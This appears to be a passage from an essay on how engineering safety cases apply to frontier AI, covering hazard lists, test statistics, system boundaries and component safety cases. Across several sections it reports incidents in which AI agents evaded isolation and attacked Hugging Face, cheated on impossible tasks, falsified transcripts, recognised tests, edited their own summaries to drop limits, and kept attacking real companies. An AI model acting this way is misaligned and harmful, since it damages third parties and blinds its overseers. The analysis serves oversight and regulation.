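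The older regimes were also designed for technology that stays fairly settled. A review every five years makes sense for an offshore platform that will stand for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. A model could even be replaced within the six months that British officials get to read an offshore safety case. An AI regulator would therefore have to accept much of the argument in advance, such as the developer's methods, safeguards and rules for changes, and examine only what is new in each model.

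## The assumption that the failure modes are known

To calculate residual risk, an analyst takes each hazard on the list, multiplies its expected frequency (f) by the harm it would do (h), with the safeguards counted, and adds up the results:

residual risk = f₁ × h₁ + f₂ × h₂ + … + fₙ × hₙ

Here n is the number of hazards on the list. A hazard that nobody listed has no term in the sum, which in effect sets its risk to zero. In the invented chatbot example, leaving out one method of attack made the calculated risk 21 times too low, even if the developer had measured each safeguard's failure rate correctly.

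### Why engineers can often list the hazards

Lee and colleagues observed in January 2026 that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes. They describe modern AI systems as having the opposite properties.

A pressure cooker consists of metal, rubber, water and steam, and physics limits what these can do. Engineers also have a long record of how its valves fail. And because the designer decided what each part is for, they can recognise any departure from that purpose as a possible failure.

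The developer of a general-purpose model has much less information to work from. It sets a simple training objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and finds out afterwards what the model has learned to do. The model may be only a few months old, so it has hardly any failure history. Methods like HAZOP are also hard to apply, because guide words such as "no" and "late" only make sense if somebody has specified what should happen. Specifying this is easy for the chatbot's filter, but nobody can do it for every task that users might invent for a general-purpose model.

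The contrast is one of degree. Westinghouse's engineers understood uranium but still missed its build-up in their scrubber, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that older safety cases already deal with human operators and gradual changes in use. Much of the system around a model is also ordinary software, which engineers can analyse in the usual way. A developer's hazard list may therefore be fairly complete for account checks and access controls but have large gaps for the model itself.

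### What a clean test result proves

Developers try to fill these gaps by testing. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit.

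In ten million uses, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures. The clean result can't rule out that many, though it doesn't predict them. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has only a 1% chance of showing up in 1,000 tests, but would happen about 100 times in ten million uses.

Some developers now test on a scale that can reveal rare failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's replies in ordinary conversation would violate the company's harassment policy. To get this figure, OpenAI had the new model write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations and used software to label the results. This works well for violations that somebody has already defined. OpenAI also searched these simulated conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none, but such a search can only find what occurs in conversations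 like those.

The 0.3% figure holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the developer wrote 50 test questions and reworded each of them 20 times, it effectively has closer to 50 tests than 1,000, and the upper bound rises to about 6%. If the tests don't resemble real use, the developer has no bound on failures in real use.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

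In 2026, Apollo Research counted how often OpenAI's models stated in their written reasoning that someone was testing their alignment. The news site Forkast reports that this happened in 43% of samples for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may recognise them without writing this down. OpenAI cautions in its system card against treating the drop as simply good news, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

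If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, only the tests it doesn't recognise give any information about real use. If it recognises 43% of 1,000 tests, 570 remain, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 0.5%. If it recognises 90%, the bound rises to 3%. A regulator could accept a bound of 0.5%, but nobody knows the true share of tests recognised, since the model may recognise tests without mentioning it. The tests for the most dangerous behaviour may also be the easiest to recognise, and an average over all tests would hide this.

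Better test results may not resolve this uncertainty either. METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and observed that the model reasoned a good deal about its test environment. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It considered this impossible to check with ordinary pre-release tests, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

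### Estimating what remains unseen

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a search has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose testers attack a chatbot, record 200 failures and sort them into types, and 20 types contain only one failure each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 20 divided by 200, or 10%.

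This is because 20 of the 200 failures were each the only one of their type, so any of those 20 would have been a new type of failure if the testers had found it last.

An analyst can use the same count to replace the zero in the residual-risk sum. If the testers found their 200 failures in 100,000 tests, the chance that the next test produces a new type of failure is about 20 in 100,000, or one in 5,000. In ten million similar uses, the developer should expect about 2,000 failures of types missing from its list. The estimate doesn't identify those failures or measure how much harm they would do.

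The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts its findings. If the developer files all 20 one-off failures under "miscellaneous", no type appears only once and the estimate falls to zero. A regulator who asks for the estimate should also ask for the list of types and read the one-off failures herself.

The calculation assumes that the next failure comes from the same source as the previous ones. Adversaries make this assumption false because they look for types of failure the developer hasn't found and share what works. A type that never appeared in testing can therefore become the most common within a week.

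Failure counts also become unreliable when a new version of a model is introduced, because they describe the old version. Behaviour can change even within one training run. OpenAI reviewed a run that had contributed to one of its research models and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as unauthorised data sharing, had risen sharply. A count of serious cases early in that run would have understated how frequent they later became.

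### The Hugging Face incident

That research model accounted for most of the activity in the best-documented failure of a frontier developer's safeguards so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents running on the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had never intended to release the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved.

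Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

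These agents knew they were in a test, which seems to have made them behave worse. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. METR had not read OpenAI's account before publication and did not check it. A regulator who relies on a developer's failure counts would need to know which records the counts come from and whether a model could have altered those records.

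METR's investigation was also limited. The team spent six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the text, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, which excluded the earlier events in training.

The evidence about those events therefore comes mostly from the company. In OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it describes several warning signs:

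- In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet through it. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cyber test in which agents were using the service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
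- On 4 July, the agents' activity made the service unavailable. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, fixed the weaknesses they had found, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The agents had a new message board the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of this communication. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

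### Listed and underrated, or never listed

A developer can miss a hazard, or list it in the analysis but underestimate it, as the Nimrod team did with the hot air duct. The table compares OpenAI's earlier documents with the later findings.

| Behaviour | What OpenAI had reported before the attack | What investigators found | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading the developer's controls | Listed in May under loss of control, with tiers that were mostly exploratory | Agents got past the controls on internet access | Listed and underrated |
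| Getting round restrictions to finish a task | More common than in the previous model, but at a low absolute rate | Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat | Listed and underrated |
| Attacking a well-defended target from start to finish | GPT-5.6 Sol could not do this in tests | Agents, mostly running the research model, broke into Hugging Face | Listed, but tested on a different model |
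| Large numbers of isolated agents working together | Attempts to get another instance of the model to hide evidence | About 1,200 agents shared messages, and about 700 joined the attack | Closest to unlisted |

The entries about restrictions and attacks come from the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI published the card on 9 July, when agents were already using the new message board. The entries about attempts to hide evidence come from METR's June assessment, which relied on incidents OpenAI had reported to it.

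Most of the incident therefore belongs in the "underrated" category. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem. The cyber test's creators had also warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later confirmed that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI seems not to have expected the combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and a way for them to communicate, which it calls a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". But an integrated hazard analysis is supposed to look for such combinations, and agents had been leaving each other notes since May.

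The scope of OpenAI's policies may have contributed. OpenAI limits its Frontier Governance Framework to risks that are "foreseeable and material", and applies it to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 one level below Critical for cyberattacks, so its older Preparedness Framework did not require safeguards during development. A hazard analyst working mainly from these policies would have focused mostly on released products.

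OpenAI can reply that the incident doesn't show its analysis of those products was wrong. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it found that the instructions and software in its coding product reduced agents' tendency to break into other systems by more than 99%. This is a fair point about the products, although OpenAI ran the experiments itself after learning what to look for.

The two kinds of error call for different remedies. If a hazard was never listed, the developer needs a better way of searching. A listed hazard needs an independent reviewer to challenge its rating, and staff need a rule that lets them stop before they understand the danger. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for the most serious alerts. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under such a rule, the staff on call in June would have needed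 a reason to let the test continue.

### Searching for unsafe interactions

One reply to the problem of unlisted failures is that analysts don't need a complete list, because STPA looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Mylius tried the method in 2025 on a hypothetical AI company where an agent helps with research and might leak the company's code.

He analysed one of 18 hazards and traced four unsafe commands to their possible causes. In one scenario, a software fault leaves the agent's memory intact after a reset, and nobody checks whether the reset worked. In another, the agent hides notes in ordinary files to get round the resets. A human auditor might come to trust the agent too much after working with it for a long time. The safety team might detect a leak but delay the shutdown under pressure to finish the research.

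Some of this resembles what happened at OpenAI a year later. The 18 hazards included unauthorised communication channels, and OpenAI's agents left notes in a place meant for something else. Staff who saw the warning signs let a test continue. There is no evidence that competitive pressure influenced that decision, but an analyst would have been right to ask what would happen if nobody stopped the test.

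The similarity is encouraging but doesn't show that STPA would have prevented the incident. Mylius took his hazards from a threat model he assumed already existed, so his study doesn't test whether STPA can produce a complete list of hazards. His note-taking agent was communicating with its later self, whereas OpenAI's agents were communicating with one another. He also doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and no second team analysed the same company with another method. An analyst can miss a route between two agents if it isn't on the diagram, and what the diagram includes depends partly on where the system's boundary is set.

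STPA can help even when the list of causes is incomplete. An analyst who identifies unauthorised channels as a hazard derives the constraint that agents must not create them. The developer can then monitor for violations of that constraint, including those whose causes nobody predicted. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July.

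### Adding incidents to the list

Another reply is that the list grows with experience. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes further cases of unexpected behaviour that OpenAI has published. In one, which OpenAI found 27 times, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal limits. In two others, agents shared information through a software repository and a public file-hosting site, much as the agents had done in July. An analyst at another company could now add all six cases to her own list.

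But she can't tell from the cases how common the behaviour is. OpenAI warns against using them to measure frequency, and admits that its earlier disclosures were ad hoc. Outsiders also can't make the Good-Turing estimate if a developer publishes only selected cases, because they need the full count, including the dull and repeated failures. METR has called on companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would be expensive, since METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, on the Hugging Face investigation alone.

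A record also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff had seen agents passing notes by late May, more than six weeks before the attack, so the company had the information it needed to extend its list.

### Leaving room for the unlisted

A developer can also accept that its list is incomplete and leave a safety margin. Suppose a regulator allows the listed hazards to account for only a tenth of the threshold. The chatbot, with a calculated rate of 0.001 harmful events a year and a threshold of 0.01, would just pass, leaving 0.009 for unlisted hazards. But splitting a project into harmless questions adds about 0.02 events a year, so even a tenfold margin would have been too small.

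A developer could base the margin on its own record by comparing its hazard lists for earlier models with the failures that later occurred. If a fifth of the harm came from unlisted hazards, the listed hazards should account for no more than four-fifths of the threshold. A regulator could check this, but a young company's record is unlikely to contain the rare catastrophes that matter most.

In a limited release, the developer first lets a small number of people use the model. A trial of 300,000 uses has about a 95% chance of revealing a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. The trial would produce about three such failures on average, compared with about 100 in ten million uses. Accepting those few failures is reasonable if the harm is small or reversible. A limited release works less well against attackers, who may not be among the trial users or may save their methods for the full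 release.

It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened during internal testing, where the equivalent precaution is to start with smaller training runs. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller ones to test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also strengthened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

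Smaller runs can still give false reassurance. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them work, and that serious unauthorised communication became more common as training went on. A short run with less persistent agents might have shown neither. A regulator could therefore ask for the same measurements at several points in each run and require the developer to pause if serious cases become more frequent.

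## The assumption that the system has fixed boundaries

A safety case holds only for the system, setting and period it specifies. For example, showing that a pressure cooker is safe for home cooking does not show that it is safe in a restaurant kitchen, or at home after ten years with the same rubber seal. Engineers use the term "system boundary" for the line between what an analysis covers and what it treats as outside conditions. The safety argument often relies on those outside conditions, so they still matter.

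Barrett and colleagues drew such a boundary for their imaginary robotics company, which wanted an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. "Merging" a change means adding it to the product's code.

| Part of the statement | What it contained |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Gemini 2.5 as the company had set it up, with its permissions and surrounding software, the checks on the code it writes, and changes to the robots that limit the harm from bad code |
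| Outside, but relied on | The model as Google supplies it, the internet, the company's other departments, the law |
| Period | Three months, during which an updated model may not merge code until the company has checked the argument again |

The model as supplied is outside the boundary of the company's safety argument. The company can vouch for its own settings and checks, but it has to take the model on trust. If Google's safety argument doesn't cover the model's use in robot software, then no safety argument covers it.

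The choice of boundary also affects whether developers can make a convincing safety argument. The researchers could not make one for the coding agent alone. Doing so became feasible once they extended the boundary to include the robots and the company's software development process, because they could then add safeguards to both.

### Tools, added software and other agents

A developer tests a model with particular instructions, tools and surrounding software, and a change to any of these can change the risk. For example, a model that could only write about bank transfers can make them once it has access to an account.

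Added software can enable a model to do a task it could not do reliably alone. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, and the developer concludes that it is too unreliable to be a threat. A user then writes a program that lets the model try 20 times and recognises a success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The model is the same, but an argument based on single attempts no longer applies. Barrett and colleagues recorded a similar objection to Google DeepMind's safety case, that tools, memory and accumulated context might make a model stealthier than it was in the tests.

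Customers can also fine-tune a model on their own data, which may weaken the refusals the developer tested. Other agents are part of the setting too. For example, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate worked together to attack Hugging Face.

Older industries face fewer changes of this kind. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineers treated deployment as the critical decision and examined later updates less closely. Developers of general-purpose models work much faster, and their users can adapt a model after it goes on sale.

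### Customers who build on the model

McDermid and his co-authors at the University of York use a humanoid robot to show how much hazards and safeguards depend on the setting. In a care home, the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. A manufacturer that analysed only the factory could have a good safety argument for the maintenance staff, but it would not cover people in a care home.

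They call this analysis of a product in its setting "downstream" safety. Most frontier AI developers focus on "upstream" safety, which concerns dangers a model could pose in almost any setting, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

A customer can't simply reuse a developer's safety case. Barrett and colleagues tried to use DeepMind's for their robotics company and found that it did not fit. DeepMind's case covered only use inside Google and relied on the oversight there. As the researchers put it, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The harm thresholds also differed. The robotics company wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million, while reviewers had interpreted "severe harm" in DeepMind's case as $1 billion.

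DeepMind never offered its safety case for this purpose, so the mismatch is not a flaw in the original document. But much of the argument depended on oversight, and a customer who read only the label "inability" would expect the conclusion to hold wherever the model was used.

### A coding model without its reviewers

An invented example shows how a claim can fail even when the model stays the same. A developer assesses a coding model assuming that a person reviews every change before it goes into a product. It expects a typical customer to make 10,000 changes a year, of which one in 1,000 contains a dangerous fault. Reviewers catch 95% of those faults. The developer's limit is one dangerous fault a year in the finished product.

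A firm that makes medical pumps buys the model and automatically merges the model's changes if they pass software tests. The tests catch 60% of the dangerous faults. Since nobody has to wait for a reviewer, the firm makes five times as many changes.

| | As the developer assessed it | At the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a year | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Changes with a dangerous fault | 10 | 50 |
| Share of those faults caught | 95% | 60% |
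| Dangerous faults that reach the product | 0.5 | 20 |
| Limit of one a year | Met | Missed |

The product has 40 times as many dangerous faults. The weaker check accounts for a factor of eight, and the larger number of changes for a factor of five.

The developer's claim that the model makes a dangerous mistake in one change in 1,000 may still be true. The claim that reviewers catch 95% of these mistakes is also true, but it is irrelevant because the firm has no reviewers. The claims that a person reviews every change and that a customer makes about 10,000 changes a year are false, and so is the conclusion. Testing the model again would not reveal any of these problems.

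The firm's position could be even worse than the table shows. If the model also wrote the software tests, the same misreading of a requirement might produce both faulty code and a test that the code passes.

The firm's engineers should be the first to notice the danger, since they chose to merge changes automatically, but they can recognise it only if somebody told them that the developer's conclusion depended on human review. The developer might notice from its own records that the firm's changes go into the product seconds after the model writes them, day and night. Officials are less able to notice it. An AI regulator would read about human review in the developer's document but know nothing about the firm. The medical device regulator would see the firm's document but might learn from it only that the code had passed its tests.

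### When the stated boundary is wrong

In the pump example, the developer's description was accurate until a customer changed the setting, but in several incidents in 2026 the description was wrong from the start.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies the failed assumption as "no internet access". The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, the internet was available and neither company knew. The Claude models could therefore get online without breaking through a barrier, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through one to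 reach Hugging Face.

Because the assumption was false, the test environment was not sealed. The assumption had also made it seem safe to run the models without the filters and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products. Anthropic says these would have blocked the behaviour, but it had left them off to measure what the models themselves could do. The assumption also led the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise. An analyst who counted the supposedly sealed environment and the models' good judgement as independent safeguards would have made the same mistake as the chatbot's developer in the earlier example.

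The models' false belief only partly explains the incidents. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. Only an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This seems fair as an account of how the models got out, but less so for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

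The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. An engineer who tried to open an outside website from the affected machines would have found the problem immediately, and Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. When a safety argument depends on a boundary, testing the boundary usually takes less work than searching for the consequences of a gap in it.

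Google and Meta had similar incidents in tests run by the same outside firm, Irregular. In May, Gemini entered the systems of three real companies. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Irregular, two assumptions had failed: the name of a fictional company matched a real internet domain, and some test environments had internet access by mistake. Google said that the model stopped when it determined that the companies were real, and that it caused no damage. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had entered an outside company's system after an error in Irregular's test environment gave it internet access, according to The Insider's *Gemini во время тестов взломал три компании*.

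The assumption about internet access was the more important of the two. A name clash is harmless if the model can't reach the real company, and two of Anthropic's three incidents involved no name clash.

Since all three developers relied on one supplier, a mistake by that supplier could make several safety arguments wrong at once. No developer could see this from its own tests. Irregular notified the companies in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, but Google did not publicly confirm its incidents until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked questions. A regulator that received documents from every developer could have seen that they shared a testing firm and asked who had checked its network.

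In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An analyst who drew the system's boundary around OpenAI's own computers would have had no reason to consider the portal. An agent that can use the internet could harm anyone whose systems it can reach.

### The months before release

A safety case also has a boundary in time, and most official documents set its start at release. Suppose a developer trains a model from January to April, tests it in May, lets its own staff use it from June and starts selling it in August. Under the European Code, the Model Report is due when the model goes on sale. By then the model has existed for seven months, and the developer has run some tests with safeguards switched off in which it told the model to attack something.

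Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argued in September 2026 that the EU's AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before a model goes on the market. Incidents in test environments may therefore fall outside the Act. Apollo Research sees a smaller gap, arguing that the Act can apply as soon as a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it, and that the exemption covers research, testing and development before that point. On this reading, the Act would cover the developer's internal use in June but not the training or the tests in May.

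Both readings leave out some of the most hazardous work. A model that its developer never sells may also not get its own Model Report. That could apply to the research model in Anthropic's disclosure and to the model behind most of the activity in the Hugging Face incident. European officials would then have to rely on incident reports, voluntary disclosures, and the argument that the company should have foreseen the escape when it assessed its risks.

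A regulator with the power to do so could request a boundary statement of perhaps one page for each stage (training, testing, internal use and sale). The developer would state which version of the model it was using, what the model could reach, which safeguards were off and who had checked the barriers. For Anthropic's tests, the useful detail would have been who had checked the barriers.

### Component safety cases

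Suppliers in other industries often sell parts without knowing exactly where customers will use them. A maker of electronic controllers can't write a safety case for every machine that might contain one. It can write a component safety case, an argument about the part alone under stated conditions. The work proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The supplier describes the use it has in mind and writes down its assumptions.
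2. It shows that the component is safe enough if those assumptions hold.
3. It gives the customer the assumptions, together with the duties that follow from them.
4. The customer compares each assumption with its own product. If one doesn't hold, it changes the product, adds a safeguard or carries out a new analysis.

Barrett and colleagues cite three established versions. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires a safety manual for the component. ISO 26262, the standard for cars, has "assumptions of use" for a part that an engineer analyses independently of any particular vehicle. The railway standard EN 50129 has "safety application conditions".

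One condition for the coding model would be that a person who understands the code reviews every change before the firm merges it. The firm would have to maintain that review or make its own safety argument before removing it. Engineers could still ignore the condition, but they would know about it, and an inspector could ask them to show how they had met it.

Barrett and colleagues call the lack of such documents from AI developers a major structural problem for a technology with millions of business users. They want developers to describe how a model can fail, so that customers don't have to discover it themselves. They also want developers to provide test results for an identified version of the model, which customers can use to estimate their own risk.

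The most useful component safety case would be an inability argument made without assumptions about oversight, because it would hold for every customer. The researchers expect such arguments to become impossible for the most capable models. An argument that a model is safe everywhere because it is aligned would also work, but they know of no such argument. Most customers would therefore need a safety case with many conditions.

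McDermid and colleagues are sceptical about how well this works even for simple parts. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or one or two motors driving only the rear wheels. Analysing all these arrangements was harder than analysing the single arrangement in an actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

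Developers also have an incentive to write conditions that nobody can meet. If a developer requires customers to "verify all outputs", it shifts responsibility to them without helping them meet it. A regulator could test a condition by asking several ordinary customers to show how they comply. If none of them can, the developer should not count that condition as a safeguard in its safety case. Descriptions of a model's weaknesses would also help attackers, so the developer would have to decide what to tell millions of customers and what to share only with those in safety-critical industries.

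### Dynamic safety cases

A written condition is useful only while somebody checks it. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024. In these cases, the developer links claims in its argument to indicators it monitors, and sets the value at which each one triggers a revision. Lee and colleagues adopt the idea in their templates by connecting claims to live measurements.

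For the coding model, the claim is that a person reviews every change, and the indicator is the share of merged changes with a recorded human approval. If the share falls below 99% in any week, somebody has to investigate and either restore the review or revise the safety case. The developer has to decide in advance what happens to the model in the meantime. In the imaginary robotics company, an updated model is automatically blocked from merging code until the company has revalidated it.

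The choice of indicator affects how soon anyone finds the problem. If the pump firm counted only dangerous faults in finished pumps, about five would reach the product in the first three months, and some might stay undiscovered for longer. If it monitored human approvals, it would find the problem within a week. Indicators tied to the assumptions can warn of a problem before anyone is harmed. Similarly, a daily attempt to reach the internet from the test machines would have alerted Anthropic and Irregular in April.

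Monitoring also has a boundary problem, because the record of approvals is on the firm's computers while the safety case belongs to the developer. The firm may not want to share information about how it writes software. The firm and the developer would have to agree on who collects each indicator and who receives the alarm. Indicators also cover only what somebody thought to measure, so a dynamic safety case can't detect a change in use that nobody anticipated.

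A developer may detect a problem too late to undo the harm. Barrett and colleagues point out that switching off a coding agent does not remove its code from products that have already shipped. They also note that a model's capabilities could grow within the three months that their safety case covers. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore show that, before serious harm occurs, it can detect a problem, stop the system and repair what the system has already done.

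Frequent revisions create work for the regulator as well. Lee and colleagues propose a registry that keeps every checked version of a safety case, so that officials can trace what changed. Without one, an official might rely on evidence about a version of the model no longer in use.

### The model's argument inside a larger one

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, starts instead with the product and the people it affects. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, connects the technical claims with the social and ethical ones, and builds on established safety engineering.

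The top layer of the safety case is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. It rests on an argument about the safety of the whole system, which rests on arguments about each AI model. For the pump firm, the ethical argument would address whether patients are bearing a risk so that the firm can write software faster. The system argument would cover the pump, its software tests and the nurses who use it, and the argument about the coding model would be one part of its support.

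In the York scheme, the system argument has to show that the system stays safe both within and outside its intended conditions. The pump firm would have to consider what happens if its tests stop working or if someone gives the model a task it was not meant for. A developer that only states the system's boundary can leave these questions to the customer.

One of York's examples connects a hospital hazard with the training of a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis. A sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure can harm the patient. The model recommended large sudden changes in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made them in 3%. After the researchers changed the training to penalise such changes, the model's share fell to 8%. They could do this because they controlled the model, but the pump firm usually can't retrain a general-purpose model. It can add its own checks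 or ask the developer for a change, so the larger argument still depends on what the developer is willing to supply.

The York approach suggests a way to divide responsibility. Habli and colleagues accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are worrying in any setting. The developer has to answer for those, because no customer can test for them properly, while the customer has to answer for harms that depend on its own product. Responsibility is least clear where one party's argument relies on the other's, as with human review in the pump example. The assumptions of use should cover these cases, and both parties should sign them.

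Habli also co-wrote the paper on upstream and downstream safety and York's critique of existing AI safety cases, so these works represent one school of thought. The BIG argument is still mainly a structure, and Habli and colleagues say the field urgently needs case studies of real systems.

### Narrowing the claim

None of these methods gives a developer a complete list of uses for a general-purpose model. A component safety case covers the uses its author imagined, monitoring covers the changes someone chose to measure, and the larger York argument must start from a known product.

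The developer can shorten the list by limiting access. It could offer automatic merging only to firms that have submitted their own safety argument, withhold certain tools from unidentified users, or block any merge that lacks a recorded approval. The claim then covers fewer situations, and the developer can enforce its limits. A developer that has published its model's files can't do this, because anyone with a copy can remove the limits.

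Even an enforced limit can fail to serve its purpose. If the pump firm had to record an approval for each of its 50,000 changes a year, it would need about 200 approvals every working day. At ten minutes each, these would require more than four full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have less than two and a half minutes for each change and would probably catch fewer than 95% of the dangerous faults. These approvals would still meet the condition on paper, so the developer should also monitor how long the reviews take.

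A narrow claim is easier to defend but protects fewer people. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask whether a safety case makes sense only because its author has narrowed the system boundary. A regulator can check this by asking how much of the model's actual use falls inside the boundary. If the developer's argument assumes human review but a third of its customers merge changes automatically, the developer has given no safety argument for those customers.
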